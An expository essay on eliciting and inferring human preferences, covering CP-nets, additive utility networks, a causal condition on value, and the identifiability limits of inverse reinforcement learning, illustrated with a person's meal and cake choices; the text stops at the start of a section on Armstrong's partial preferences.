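To state the reading exactly, let x and x′ be two values of one feature, and let y be a list of values for all the other features. Ana prefers x to x′ ceteris paribus if

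xy ≻ x′y for every y.

Suppose a meal consists of curry or stew, white or red wine, and fruit or cheese. That makes eight meals and 28 pairs of meals. If Ana says that she prefers white wine to red, other things being equal, she commits herself to four of the 28 comparisons, one for each combination of main course and dessert. If she prefers red wine with stew, her statement is false. Her statement doesn't cover pairs that differ in more than the wine. Even if she also prefers fruit to cheese, it doesn't follow that she prefers white wine with cheese to red wine with fruit, or the reverse.

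### A meal in three tables

Ana can avoid the false statement about wine by making it conditional on the main course. A *CP-net*, short for conditional preference network, is a set of such conditional statements. For each feature, the person names its parents, the other features that affect her preferences about it. She then fills in a table that ranks the feature's values for every combination of its parents' values. Drawing an arrow to each feature from each of its parents gives a graph.

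Suppose Ana's choice of main course depends on nothing else, her choice of wine depends on the main course, and her choice of dessert depends on the wine:

| Feature | Condition | Ana's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | none | curry over stew |
| Wine | with curry | white over red |
| Wine | with stew | red over white |
| Dessert | with white wine | fruit over cheese |
| Dessert | with red wine | cheese over fruit |

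Each row applies whatever the remaining features are, so with curry she prefers white wine whether she ends with fruit or cheese. To compare meals that differ in several features, a program looks for a series of improvements that each change one feature. Take stew with red wine and fruit, and curry with white wine and cheese, which have nothing in common:

1. From stew, red and fruit to stew, red and cheese, because she prefers cheese with red wine.
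2. From there to curry, red and cheese, because she prefers curry.
3. From there to curry, white and cheese, because she prefers white wine with curry.

By transitivity, she prefers the last meal to the first. Boutilier and colleagues proved that this method never gives a wrong answer. They also proved that, in a graph without loops, if no series of improvements leads from one meal to another, some ranking that fits all her answers puts the first meal above the second.

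Ana's five answers produce this ranking, from best to worst:

1. curry, white, fruit
2. curry, white, cheese
3. curry, red, cheese
4. curry, red, fruit *and* stew, red, cheese (undecided)
5. stew, red, fruit
6. stew, white, fruit
7. stew, white, cheese

The tables don't determine the order of the two meals in fourth place. No improvement replaces curry with stew, so no series of improvements leads from the curry meal to the stew meal. The only way to improve stew, red and cheese is to replace the stew with curry, and every meal from then on is better than both. The curry meal has the wrong wine for its main course and the wrong dessert for its wine, while the stew meal has only the less preferred main course. The tables don't determine whether one large fault is worse than two smaller ones. Ana might still be able to rank the two meals immediately if someone asked her, so they are not necessarily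 incomparable in the earlier sense.

Ana's five answers have settled 27 of the 28 pairs. If her preferences about wine and dessert had not depended on anything, she would have given three answers, which would have settled only 19 pairs. The dependent version settles more because it gives parents priority, a consequence that Boutilier and colleagues call somewhat surprising. This priority implies that Ana prefers curry with red wine to stew with red wine, even though red is wrong for the curry and right for the stew. She may not have meant this, since someone who says "I prefer curry to stew" may be imagining each dish with a wine that suits it.

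The problem is worse if she is indifferent between the main courses. Then curry with white wine is better than curry with red, which is as good as stew with red, which is better than stew with white, which is as good as curry with white, so curry with white would be better than itself. One remedy is to treat the main course and wine as a single feature with four values. Another is to let her preference for each depend on the other, so that she prefers curry with white wine and stew with red.

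The second remedy puts a loop in the graph. In *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (2014), Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues discuss a similar diner, who wants meat with red wine and fish with white. They note that no loop-free net gives the same preferences. Boutilier and colleagues restrict most of their work to loop-free nets, partly because they found it difficult to think of reasonable nets with loops. The diner's preferences seem reasonable, but a loop can make the statements contradictory. If Ana wanted white wine with curry and red with stew, but also curry with red wine and stew with white, the improvements would go round in a circle. A loop-free net with strict preferences never has this problem.

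### What a program can work out, and how fast

Finding the best meal in a loop-free net takes time proportional to the number of features. The program goes through the features, parents first, and picks the best value for each given what it has already picked, which gives curry, then white wine, then fruit. If only red wine is left, it picks curry, red wine and cheese. Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that does this for medical records. A doctor specifies how the images and notes should appear together, and when a reader opens one scan, the program rearranges everything else to suit.

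It can be much harder to determine whether a person's answers imply that one meal is better than another, because the order of the improvements matters. In the three-step example, suppose the program had changed the main course first and then the wine. It would have reached curry, white and fruit, which is the best meal, and no improvement leads from there to cheese. The difficulty depends on the shape of the graph. For n features with two values each, the results are:

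| Shape of the graph | Difficulty of comparing two given meals |
|---|---|
| Tree (each feature has at most one parent) | time grows with n² |
| No loops even if one ignores the arrows' directions, and few parents per feature | polynomial time |
| At most one directed path between any two features | NP-complete |
| Loops allowed | PSPACE-complete |

Every known method for solving an NP-complete problem takes exponential time in the worst case, and PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard. Boutilier and colleagues established the first three results. Goldsmith and colleagues established the last, and also showed that checking whether the statements contradict each other is just as hard when there are loops. Ana's net is a tree, so it falls into the easiest class.

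A program that only needs to list meals in a sensible order can avoid the hard problem. If the net has no loops, the program can quickly pick one of any two meals to put first without contradicting the person's answers, and it can sort a whole menu this way. But the order it gives an undecided pair is arbitrary, so another program would be wrong to treat the list as Ana's full ranking.

The number of questions needed to learn a net also depends on its shape. If Ana has already named the parents, she gives one answer per row. If she hasn't, but each feature has two values and at most one parent, a program can find the parent by elimination. It asks about the wine twice, first with all the other features at their first values and then with all of them at their second. If her answers agree, the wine has no parent. If they differ, the program changes half of the other features back and asks again,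 and each answer halves the number of possible parents. With ten features, this takes at most six questions per feature, or 60 in total for 1,024 possible meals.

Without a limit on parents, Ana's preference about wine could reverse in just one of the 512 combinations of the other nine features, and a program would have to ask about all 512 to rule that out. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) gives algorithms that learn tree-shaped and other loop-free nets by asking questions, and proves that these algorithms are near-optimal.

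The count of 60 assumes that Ana makes no mistakes. If her answers changed as often as those in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, she would answer roughly four to twelve of the 60 differently if asked again. Questions that vary only one feature may get more consistent answers, but one wrong answer in a table affects every comparison that relies on that row.

### Adding strengths

To settle the undecided pair, a program needs information about how much each feature matters. The simplest method is to give each option a fixed number of points and add them up. According to Boutilier and colleagues, this is common in engineering design, where users supply the weights. The method doesn't work for Ana, because if white wine always has more points than red, it will rank higher with stew too.

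The points for a wine must therefore depend on the main course. UCP-networks, which Craig Boutilier, Fahiem Bacchus and Ronen Brafman introduced in 2001, are CP-nets with such points in their tables. A related family, GAI (generalised additive independence) networks, adds up terms for overlapping groups of features, such as main course with wine and wine with dessert.

Suppose curry is worth m points and stew 0, a wine that suits the main course is worth 2, and a dessert that suits the wine is worth 1. Curry, red and fruit then totals m, while stew, red and cheese totals 3. Ana prefers curry to stew whatever the wine, so m must be above 2. Both m = 2.5 and m = 4 therefore fit her five answers, but in the undecided pair the stew meal ranks higher if m = 2.5 and the curry meal ranks higher if m = 4.

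A gamble can supply the missing number. The best meal totals m + 3 and the worst totals 0. If Ana finds curry, red and fruit exactly as good as a 4/7 chance of the best meal and a 3/7 chance of the worst, then m = 4/7 × (m + 3), so m = 4. She needs another gamble to compare the weights of wine and dessert. Larger nets need more of these answers, and the learner has to put the numbers from different tables on one scale.

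Assuming more about the person can also settle more pairs. In *Computation and Complexity of Preference Inference Based on Hierarchical Models*, Wilson, George and O'Sullivan (2015) describe inference in CP-nets as relatively cautious. They study people who compare options lexicographically, starting with the most important criterion. Suppose dinners get penalty points for taste, effort and washing-up, listed in that order. Curry has (0, 2, 1), soup (1, 2, 0) and pizza (2, 0, 0). If Ana prefers curry to pizza, taste must come before the other two criteria, since pizza does better on both. So she also prefers curry to soup and soup to pizza.

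One answer was enough to rank three dinners, but the ranking may be wrong if Ana would give up some taste to save effort. These inferences are quick to compute if no two criteria are equally important, but are intractable in general if pairs of criteria may tie. In *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, George and Ozaki (2025) call CP-nets perhaps the most convincing of several earlier models, but less tractable. They use importance orders instead.

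### Using causes to decide what carries over

None of these methods shows which of Ana's answers would still hold if her circumstances changed. In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, Vassend (2026) proposes a way to find out. An arrow in Vassend's graphs means that one thing causes another, whereas an arrow in a CP-net means that one preference depends on another feature. The causes constrain which dependencies a person's values should have. For example, the value of a headache pill depends on whether one has a headache, but this dependence should disappear if the pill turns out to have no effect.

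Vassend defines the value of x given y as what x adds once y is already there:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

If having a headache has a utility of −10, and having a headache and taking a pill has a utility of −3, then the pill adds 7. Vassend proves that, under mild conditions, subtraction is, up to a constant factor, the only rule that stays consistent when a utility function's scale and origin change.

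The condition itself concerns a variable X, its direct effects Ch(X), and any other variables N that are not causes of X, direct or indirect:

u(X | Ch(X), N) = u(X | Ch(X))

In other words, X's direct effects *screen off* N, meaning that once we know them, N makes no difference to what X adds. In Vassend's main example, an antibiotic can relieve a patient's symptoms and can cause an adverse reaction. Both affect the length of the hospital stay and the patient's welfare. A risk factor makes the reaction more likely. If we know whether the symptoms improved and whether a reaction occurred, we learn nothing more from the risk factor about the value the antibiotic adds. If we don't know, the risk factor may matter, but it should stop mattering if researchers discover that it doesn't cause reactions.

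Background facts still matter to the decision. A fact that makes relief more likely raises the antibiotic's expected utility by changing the probabilities.

Vassend derives the condition from three assumptions. First, all of a variable's later effects come through its direct effects, so they don't change what it adds once the direct effects are known. Second, an intervention leaves utilities unchanged in any part of the graph it doesn't alter. Third, the value of an intervention depends only on what it causes. The third seems the most disputable, since some people think motives matter too. Vassend replies that the condition allows for this, because a motive is a cause of the act and the condition doesn't screen off causes.

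If the condition holds, total utility is a sum with one term for each variable, u(X | Ch(X)). This makes it possible to update only part of a utility function:

- If someone intervenes to set a variable, only the terms for its direct causes need revision.
- If someone discovers an effect that the graph left out, they need a term for that effect and new terms for its direct causes.

In Vassend's illustration, high welfare is worth 100, relief 10, a long stay −10 and a reaction −30, and the antibiotic itself adds 5 if it brings relief without a reaction. A patient with high welfare, relief, a short stay and no reaction then has a total of 100 + 10 + 5 = 115. If doctors can prevent the reaction with another treatment, the antibiotic's term has to be elicited again, given relief alone. Vassend supposes it is now 2. The terms for welfare, length of stay and relief carry over, so the total is 112.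 The initial elicitation is also reduced, since the full example has eight yes-or-no variables, and so 256 combinations, but requires at most 64 local values.

This is useful for extending a fragment, because a learner can work out from changes in the world which questions to ask again. So far, only proofs and invented numbers support it. Nobody has shown that people's values follow the condition, and Vassend presents it as a standard for values in many decisions, not as a description of those values.

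A causal graph cannot represent some values. How bad a lie is may depend on whether utilitarianism is true, but the truth of utilitarianism is not a cause or effect of anything in the graph. The graph must also include every shared effect of its variables. For example, someone may think that orange juice and a medicine are unrelated until they learn that together they cause a nasty side effect. Vassend leaves uncertainty about the graph, and graphs with loops, to future work.

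The condition also has difficulty with things that people want to match. It makes two variables independent in value if neither causes the other and they share no effect. This is no problem for Ana's curry and wine, which jointly affect how the meal tastes. But a collector may want two vases in different houses to match even if nobody ever sees them together, and it is hard to say what effect those vases share.

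### Equal in which respects?

All of these languages start from a list of features, and what "everything else equal" means depends on that list. Suppose a designer describes Ana's meals by main course and by whether the wine suits it, instead of by main course and wine colour. The possible meals are the same. But "I prefer curry to stew, other things being equal" now covers different pairs:

- With wine colour held fixed, it compares curry and stew with white, and curry and stew with red.
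- With suitability held fixed, it compares curry with white to stew with red, and curry with red to stew with white.

Suppose Ana ranks the meals, from best to worst, as curry with white, stew with red, curry with red, stew with white. Her statement is then true on the second reading but false on the first, because she prefers stew when the wine is red. Two designers could ask her a question in the same words and record different preferences.

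One way to remove the ambiguity is to specify which pairs of alternatives a statement covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a function that assigns pairs of complete alternatives to each statement, and the statement holds if the person has the stated preference in every pair. Someone still has to choose the function. Some logicians use whole possible worlds as the alternatives, to leave no feature out. The encyclopedia argues that nobody can think about anything so large, and suggests smaller alternatives that cover only the aspects under consideration. Armstrong's partial preferences similarly use the features in the person's own mental model.

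Boutilier and colleagues leave much of the choice to the user, who says which features affect which. They also allow features to be merged when the list causes problems. Vassend's approach gives more guidance. Ana can change the main course and the wine separately, but suitability is an effect of both. Vassend evaluates a cause with its effects held fixed, which here means comparing curry and stew with suitability held fixed. This is the reading on which Ana's statement is true. But people can also choose different variables for a causal graph, so Vassend's condition narrows the choice without eliminating it.

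A program can at least detect a bad list by asking the same question in different settings. If it asks Ana about curry and stew once with white wine and once with red, her answer changes, which shows that it can't ignore wine colour. It could then let wine and main course depend on each other, which takes four answers, puts a loop in the graph and leaves two of the six pairs of main course and wine undecided. It could instead switch to suitability, which takes two answers and leaves one pair undecided.

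## Proofs about what behaviour can reveal

A program in Ana's kitchen can ask her questions, but it will see far more of what she does. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover a reward function from such behaviour, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a designer supplies the reward and the machine looks for a good policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with introducing the method in 2000. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, which used 110 million trips to estimate a route-preference function with 360 million parameters and improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

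Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses for the reward recovered from a person's behaviour. One is imitation, where the reward only has to help the machine copy the behaviour and needn't match the person's real aims. The other is finding out what the person wants. Value learning needs the second, which is much harder.

### One behaviour, three explanations

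Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair: a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner turns a reward into a policy, so it contains all the person's rationality, irrationality and biases. The person's behaviour is π = p(R), and a program has to infer R from π alone.

Suppose Ana eats a slice of cake every day. At least three pairs fit:

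| Planner | Reward for cake | What a helpful program would do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: she does what she likes most | +1 | serve cake |
| Anti-rational: she does what she likes least | −1 | keep cake away from her |
| Habit: she eats cake whatever her reward is | 0 | nothing in particular |

All three predict that she will eat cake tomorrow, so waiting until tomorrow won't help tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward into that policy. They prove this in one line, by choosing the planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward.

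The theorem assumes that the program is already given what Ana would do in every situation, so observing her more would not help. Asking her would not help either, because her answers are also behaviour. She might say "I love cake" because she loves it, because she is anti-rational and hates it, or out of habit, whatever her preference. The same three explanations fit her answer to a single question about curry and soup. The theorem therefore still applies when the fragment is made smaller, though the silly explanations may become easier to dismiss.

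A program that doesn't know the reward function can lose a lot. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy a program follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss. Suppose Ana values cake at 1 and no cake at −1, or the reverse, and the program doesn't know which. If it always serves cake, it may lose 2 compared with the better choice. If it tosses a coin each day to decide, it loses 1 on average in either case, and no policy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

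### Why the simplest explanation need not be right

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference, known as Occam's razor, doesn't favour the theory that a woman likes cake over the theory that she hates it and always acts against her own wishes. They measure how complex something is by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Suppose the shortest program that outputs Ana's entire policy is a million bits long.

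1. Any planner and reward that explain the policy need about a million bits or more, because one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns them into the policy.
2. The habit explanation needs only about a million bits, namely the policy itself and a short instruction to ignore the reward.
3. So no explanation can be much simpler than habit.

The same is true of an explanation in which Ana always maximises her immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else. Under this explanation she never makes a mistake, even when she burns the curry. The anti-rational explanation is almost exactly as complex as the rational one, since it differs only by a minus sign in front of the planner and another in front of the reward.

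These proofs assume a programming language in which such small operations take little code. One could design a language in which the right pair is the single symbol "0", but only if one already knew the right pair. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because the habit explanation runs as fast as the policy. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This rules out the habit explanation, but if the right pair passes the test, so does the same pair with a minus sign on both the planner and the reward.

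Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The right pair would have to include the size of the effect for each good, and people disagree about what counts as a bias.

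This part of the argument is less secure. If Ana's brain computes her actions from something like goals, the shortest description of her behaviour might consist of a planner and a reward, and the right pair would then tie with habit. It could not be simpler than habit, though, and the proved part of the argument is enough to show that simplicity alone cannot select the right pair.

### What stays hidden when the planner is known

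Suppose we simply assume that Ana follows the logistic choice rule. When choices have consequences, the rule applies to Q(s, a), the reward for action a in state s plus the value of what comes next:

P(a | s) = e^Q(s, a) / Σ e^Q(s, b), where the sum runs over all actions b

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = ln Σ e^Q(s, b)

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, γ is the discount, and V is a smoothed version of the best Q available. The first and third lines give ln P(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), so

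r(s, a) = ln P(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

Ana's behaviour determines only P. As Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, explain, one can pick any values V for the states, and this formula gives a reward that produces exactly the observed behaviour. If we lower each V(s) by an amount Φ(s), the reward becomes

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

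This change is called *reward shaping*, and Φ is called the potential. Ana receives Φ when she enters a state and loses it when she leaves.

In a small example with γ = 1, Ana decides in the morning whether to buy cake and in the evening whether to eat it. If she has no cake, the evening is worth 0. Here are two rewards that differ only by shaping, with a potential of 3 for an evening with cake in the house and 0 for everything else:

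| Action | Eating reward | Shopping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buy cake | 0 | 3 |
| Don't buy cake | 0 | 0 |
| Eat the cake | 2 | −1 |
| Leave the cake | 0 | −3 |

Under the eating reward, Ana likes eating cake. Under the shopping reward, she loves buying it and dislikes eating it, but dislikes wasting it even more. In the evening, the reward for eating the cake is 2 higher than for wasting it in both cases, so she eats it 88% of the time. An evening with cake has a value of ln(e² + e⁰) ≈ 2.13 under the eating reward and ln(e⁻¹ + e⁻³) ≈ −0.87 under the shopping reward. Adding the reward for buying brings the total to 2.13 in both cases, so she buys cake 89% of the time under either reward.

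Within one environment, the difference is harmless. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards put all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, by a positive scale factor, and by moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average reward. The difference can matter when the environment changes. Suppose the bakery offers to send any cake Ana pays for straight to a shelter. A program that credits the 3 points to buying now gets 3 for buying a cake and giving it away, but only 2 for buying one and eating it, so it would send every cake to the shelter. A program with the eating reward would not use the offer.

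Ana's response to the offer shows which reward she has. If only the shelter option is available, the eating reward predicts that she will buy half the time, and the shopping reward predicts 95%. Armstrong and Mindermann report a general result from 2016 by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, that observing optimal behaviour under every possible way that actions could lead to states determines the reward except for its scale and a constant. Ana must understand each new environment, and her reward must stay the same throughout. If the planner is unknown, however, observing her in any number of bakeries doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because habit can explain her purchases in all of them.

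The other remedy is to fix the reward of one *anchor* action in each state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) traces this approach to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Suppose we set the reward for leaving the cake to 0. Ana leaves it 11.9% of the time, so V = 0 − ln 0.119 ≈ 2.13, and eating it has a reward of ln 0.881 + 2.13 ≈ 2. With an anchor in every state, a program can work backwards from the last decision to the first and determine every reward.

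But if Ana hates waste and leaving the cake is really worth −3, the program will still report the eating reward, and nothing in her behaviour will reveal the mistake. An anchor is therefore an assumption about what she values. Narrowing the fragment reduces the number of anchors, and for a single choice of dessert it may be possible to find an action she really is neutral about, but the program still hasn't observed that she is neutral.

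Even if we agree on the logistic rule, we can also disagree about what its randomness means. Kang proves that two models predict the same behaviour. In one, a person gets a bonus for keeping her choices varied. In the other, each option's value receives a random private shock, and she always picks the best option at that moment. The usual reading of the rule treats a rare choice as a mistake, but neither of these models does. If Ana picks soup one evening in ten and curry on the others, a program that serves curry every night corrects her mistakes under the usual reading. But if she picks soup because she wants it that evening, the program gives her the wrong dinner one night in ten.

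A person's behaviour can be informative even if she is not rational. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a walker must choose a direction near a hole. A rational walker moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so her choice reveals nothing about them. An optimistic walker takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An observer who knew she was optimistic would learn more from her than from the rational walker.

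### Which mistakes about the planner matter

Nobody knows Ana's planner exactly, so we need to know which errors about it are harmless. Let f be the planner the program assumes, g her actual planner, and R her true reward. Skalse and Abate suppose that, with unlimited data, the program learns a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The error is harmless if R′ always ranks policies in the same order as R.

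Their test applies if f would have given the right order had it been correct, and if g never produces behaviour that f rules out. Under those conditions, the mistake is harmless exactly when there is a transformation t that never changes the order of policies and for which

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R.

In other words, the real Ana must act like the imagined Ana with a reward that differs only in harmless ways.

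Suppose a pastry this morning is worth 3 to her and a dessert tonight is worth 5, and she can have only one. If she chooses more consistently than the program assumes, she might pick the dessert 98% of the time, as if the gap were 4 instead of 2. The program will then overestimate the gap, but the error is harmless because doubling every reward changes no ranking.

If, in the morning, she counts tonight's pleasures at only half their value, the dessert counts for 2.5 and she picks the pastry 62% of the time. A program that assumes she counts both fully will infer that the pastry is better by 0.5, when the dessert is better by 2. More data will only strengthen this wrong conclusion. No harmless change of reward can reverse the ordering.

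This example assumes that Ana's impatience is a mistake. If she endorses it, 2.5 is the right figure and the program has made no error. A designer can therefore use the test to work out what follows from a wrong planner only after someone has decided which parts of Ana's behaviour belong to the planner and which to the reward. The test is also pass or fail, so a mistake that swaps two nearly equal policies fails it just as one that reverses the whole ranking does.

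Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever have a model of human behaviour free of such errors, "except possibly for in narrow domains". This is a reason to start with a narrow domain. A designer may be able to measure how Ana discounts tonight's dessert, but could hardly measure how she discounts everything in her life.

### Learning the planner from tasks with known goals

A program could also learn the planner. If Ana tries to cook the cheapest possible dinner and spends too much, her goal is known and her mistakes show how she plans. The program can then use what it has learned when she cooks for herself.

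Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on simulated people walking through 14-by-14 grids with seven reward squares. There were six kinds of walker, each with a different way of planning. One planned optimally, one saw only nearby rewards, and two overvalued the near future, though one of these two anticipated her own temptation. The last two were overconfident and underconfident about where their steps would lead. Each kind also had a noisy version that followed the logistic rule.

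A neural network imitated the planner. In the version with known goals, it trained on 7,000 walks with known rewards and then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. In a second version, it began as a copy of an optimal planner and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. Shah and colleagues measured how much of the maximum reward one could obtain by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards. Averaging their figures over the six walkers of each type gives:

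| How the program got its planner | Walkers without noise | Noisy walkers |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed an optimal walker | 87% | 47% |
| Assumed a logistic walker | 75% | 85% |
| Learned from known goals | 87% | 92% |
| Started from an optimal planner, then adjusted | 87% | 86% |
| Learned planner and rewards together from nothing | 3% | 3% |
| Assumed an optimal walker, with exact planning instead of a network | 96% | 48% |

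Learning the planner did at least as well on average as either fixed assumption, and it was much safer when nobody knew whether the walker was noisy. Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the loss from using a neural network far outweighs the benefit. Their figures support this for walkers without noise, where exact planning scored 9 points higher. With noisy walkers, the exact planner did far worse because it wrongly assumed there was no noise. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have done better, but using one requires knowing about the noise.

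The 3% figure is the most instructive. When the program had neither known goals nor a rational starting point, its inferred rewards were almost useless, yet it predicted the walkers' moves better than the program that started from an optimal planner. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 63% to 73% of the moves of walkers without noise, compared with 56% to 64% for the other program. This is the Armstrong–Mindermann problem in a working system, and it means that a designer cannot tell whether a program has learned someone's preferences from how well it predicts that person's behaviour.

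Known goals supply the missing assumption, but only if they are correct. If Ana said she was trying to cook cheaply but secretly cared about taste, the program will mistake her taste for a planning error. The program also has to assume that she plans in the same way when she cooks for herself. Shah and colleagues think this is reasonable for variations of the same task, but expect people to have different biases in different tasks. Narrowing the domain therefore helps a good deal, because the tasks in it are similar and one can set their goals. Each new kind of task again raises the question of whether people plan in the same way.

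### Assuming that the reward is simple

Occam's razor can be useful once the planner is fixed, even though it fails when the planner is free to vary. Under the logistic rule, a reward of 0 predicts that Ana will eat her cake as often as she leaves it, so that reward no longer fits every behaviour.

Shehab and colleagues use this to recover rewards that change over time. If Ana starts a diet in March, a program could explain her behaviour with a slightly different reward every day or with two rewards and a single change. Their first method looks for the fewest changes by working backwards from the last step. It keeps the reward constant for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour, then starts another. They prove that this always finds the minimum number of changes in polynomial time, although more than one changing reward may fit the behaviour with that number.

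Their second method assumes that the reward at every moment is a weighted mixture of a few fixed features. A table whose columns are the rewards at successive times then has low rank, meaning that a few columns determine all the others. The method uses a standard approximation to look for the lowest-rank table that fits the behaviour.

They tested both methods on a simulated walker in a five-by-five grid over 50 steps. In the first test, the reward changed five times. The program found all five changes when given the walker's exact policy or 8 million sampled walks, but about one when given 200,000 walks. In the second test, a home square and a water square became more or less attractive over time. The method recovered both features, and the rewards it inferred gave nearly optimal policies in two altered grids, where two older methods did worse.

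Assuming that the reward has a simple form can resolve much of the ambiguity that shaping leaves, at least where the real reward has that form. People's tastes may not have it. For example, someone who gradually loses her taste for cake has no single day on which her reward changed. The methods also assume that the planner is known, so they do not solve the Armstrong–Mindermann problem, and they need data from millions of evenings, which Ana cannot supply. A narrower fragment of her preferences would need less data because it has fewer states and actions, but it would not show that her reward is sparse.

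### Axioms for the logistic planner

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) offers a reason for choosing the logistic planner by deriving it from axioms. Under the central axiom, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, how often a person picks one option relative to another depends only on the difference between their values, whatever else is available. A second axiom requires people to be more likely to choose better options.

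Suppose Ana chooses among cake, fruit and yoghurt. Write ψ(d) for the ratio of two options' probabilities when their values differ by d. The ratio of cake to fruit times the ratio of fruit to yoghurt must equal the ratio of cake to yoghurt, so

ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂).

The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = e^βd for some β > 0, which give the logistic rule. Pitis then adds similar axioms about how much each option contributes to the value of a menu, and derives the formula for V(s) used above.

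The axioms don't determine β. Doubling all the rewards and halving β gives the same behaviour, so choices reveal only the product of the two. A program can't conclude that Ana likes cake more than her brother does just because she chooses it more consistently.

The argument also needs at least three options. With only two, any increasing function of the difference in value satisfies the central axiom, so the axiom doesn't single out the logistic rule for pairwise comparisons. In practice the exact curve may not matter much. If Ana prefers cake to fruit two times in three and fruit to yoghurt three times in four, the logistic rule predicts that she will pick cake over yoghurt 85.7% of the time. A rule based on the normal distribution predicts 86.5%, and it would take thousands of answers to tell the two rules apart.

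Near-duplicates are a worse problem. Suppose Ana likes cake and fruit equally and picks each half the time. Adding a second, identical cake should make no difference to her, so she might pick each cake a quarter of the time and fruit half the time. A program that assumes the logistic rule would wrongly conclude that fruit is better than either cake by ln 2, or about 0.69. With ten identical cakes the error grows to ln 10, or about 2.3. Pitis describes a remedy from economics that groups similar options and applies the rule first between the groups and then within them, but someone has to decide which options are similar.

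Pitis presents the axioms as constraints on how an artificial agent *should* choose, whereas the psychologist Duncan Luce used a version of the central axiom in 1959 to model people. The derivation is a good reason to build a machine that follows the logistic rule, but evidence that Ana follows it would have to come from experiments on how people choose. Offering her only pairs of clearly different dinners avoids the duplicates, but the derivation then no longer applies because it needs a third option.

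### Stating the assumption

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that a program needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about the planner or the reward that no observation can supply. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they act irrationally, and that these judgements often agree. People must therefore already share such assumptions, and researchers could try to find the smallest sufficient set.

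How much people agree about what behaviour reveals depends on the subject. If a program asks Ana whether she wants curry or soup tonight, it need only assume that she usually names the dinner she would rather have, which few would dispute. If she works late every night, observers may disagree about whether she is ambitious or unable to stop, even after seeing everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another study in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. The assumption is therefore far more credible for a narrow fragment of preferences, but each extension to new kinds of decision will need its own assumption.

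If Ana is partly irrational, a program that has found the right pair, and so knows her reward, can often raise her total reward by overriding her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their formalism doesn't yet capture self-determination, so a designer who wants Ana to keep control has to add that requirement separately.

How a person reaches a decision may provide some of the missing information. In their example, Alice is playing poker with Bob, holds a very strong hand and calls his bet. She may want his money. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and call because his confidence convinces her that his hand is even better. The call fits both rewards, even though they are exact opposites. But if we could see that her decision depended on her cards, we would conclude that she wanted money, and if it depended on Bob's manner, that she wanted him to win. Finding Armstrong's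 partial preferences also requires examining a person's internal processes. This evidence still needs interpretation, because someone has to establish that a particular pattern in Alice's brain represents her cards and not Bob's face.

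## A toy model of preferences inside a person's mental model

In the poker example, Alice's call could not show what she wanted, but the thoughts behind it might. Armstrong spent much of 2019 turning this idea into a definition. He defined a *partial preference* as a comparison that a person makes, inside a mental model, between two situations that differ along only one axis. For example, a person who thinks "I wish I were rich" pictures being rich and being poor. Another example is not wanting to go down an alley for fear of a mugging.

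### Why the definition looks inside the head

Armstrong starts from the theorem he proved with Mindermann, that a person's behaviour is compatible with every possible reward. Mental models are part of the process that produces the behaviour, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Suppose Ana, who eats cake every day, pictures an evening with cake and an evening without it. If the evening with cake seems better to her, she wants cake. If the evening without it seems better and she eats the cake anyway, she wants to go without. If neither seems better, she is eating out of habit. Ana behaves the same way in all three cases, but the definition gives her a different preference in each.

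Armstrong calls this a *normative assumption*, because it does not follow from facts about the world. A perfect brain scan could show that Ana compared the two evenings, but not that this comparison is what she wants, because one could also define what she wants as whatever gives her pleasure, or whatever she would endorse after long reflection. The assumption also conflicts with some versions of functionalism in the philosophy of mind, since it allows two people who respond identically to everything to have different preferences.

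Few people would object to the assumption for a choice between curry and soup, but fears are harder. Someone who is afraid of flying may picture the flight as terrible and also wish they didn't. Armstrong suggests that such a fear could count as a subconscious partial preference, though he grants that this becomes tricky when the person doesn't endorse the fear. Funfair rides are trickier still, because people wouldn't want the fear to cripple them or the ride to feel perfectly bland and safe.

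### Worlds, properties and judgements

Armstrong's *One-step hypothetical preferences* builds the formal definition from these parts:

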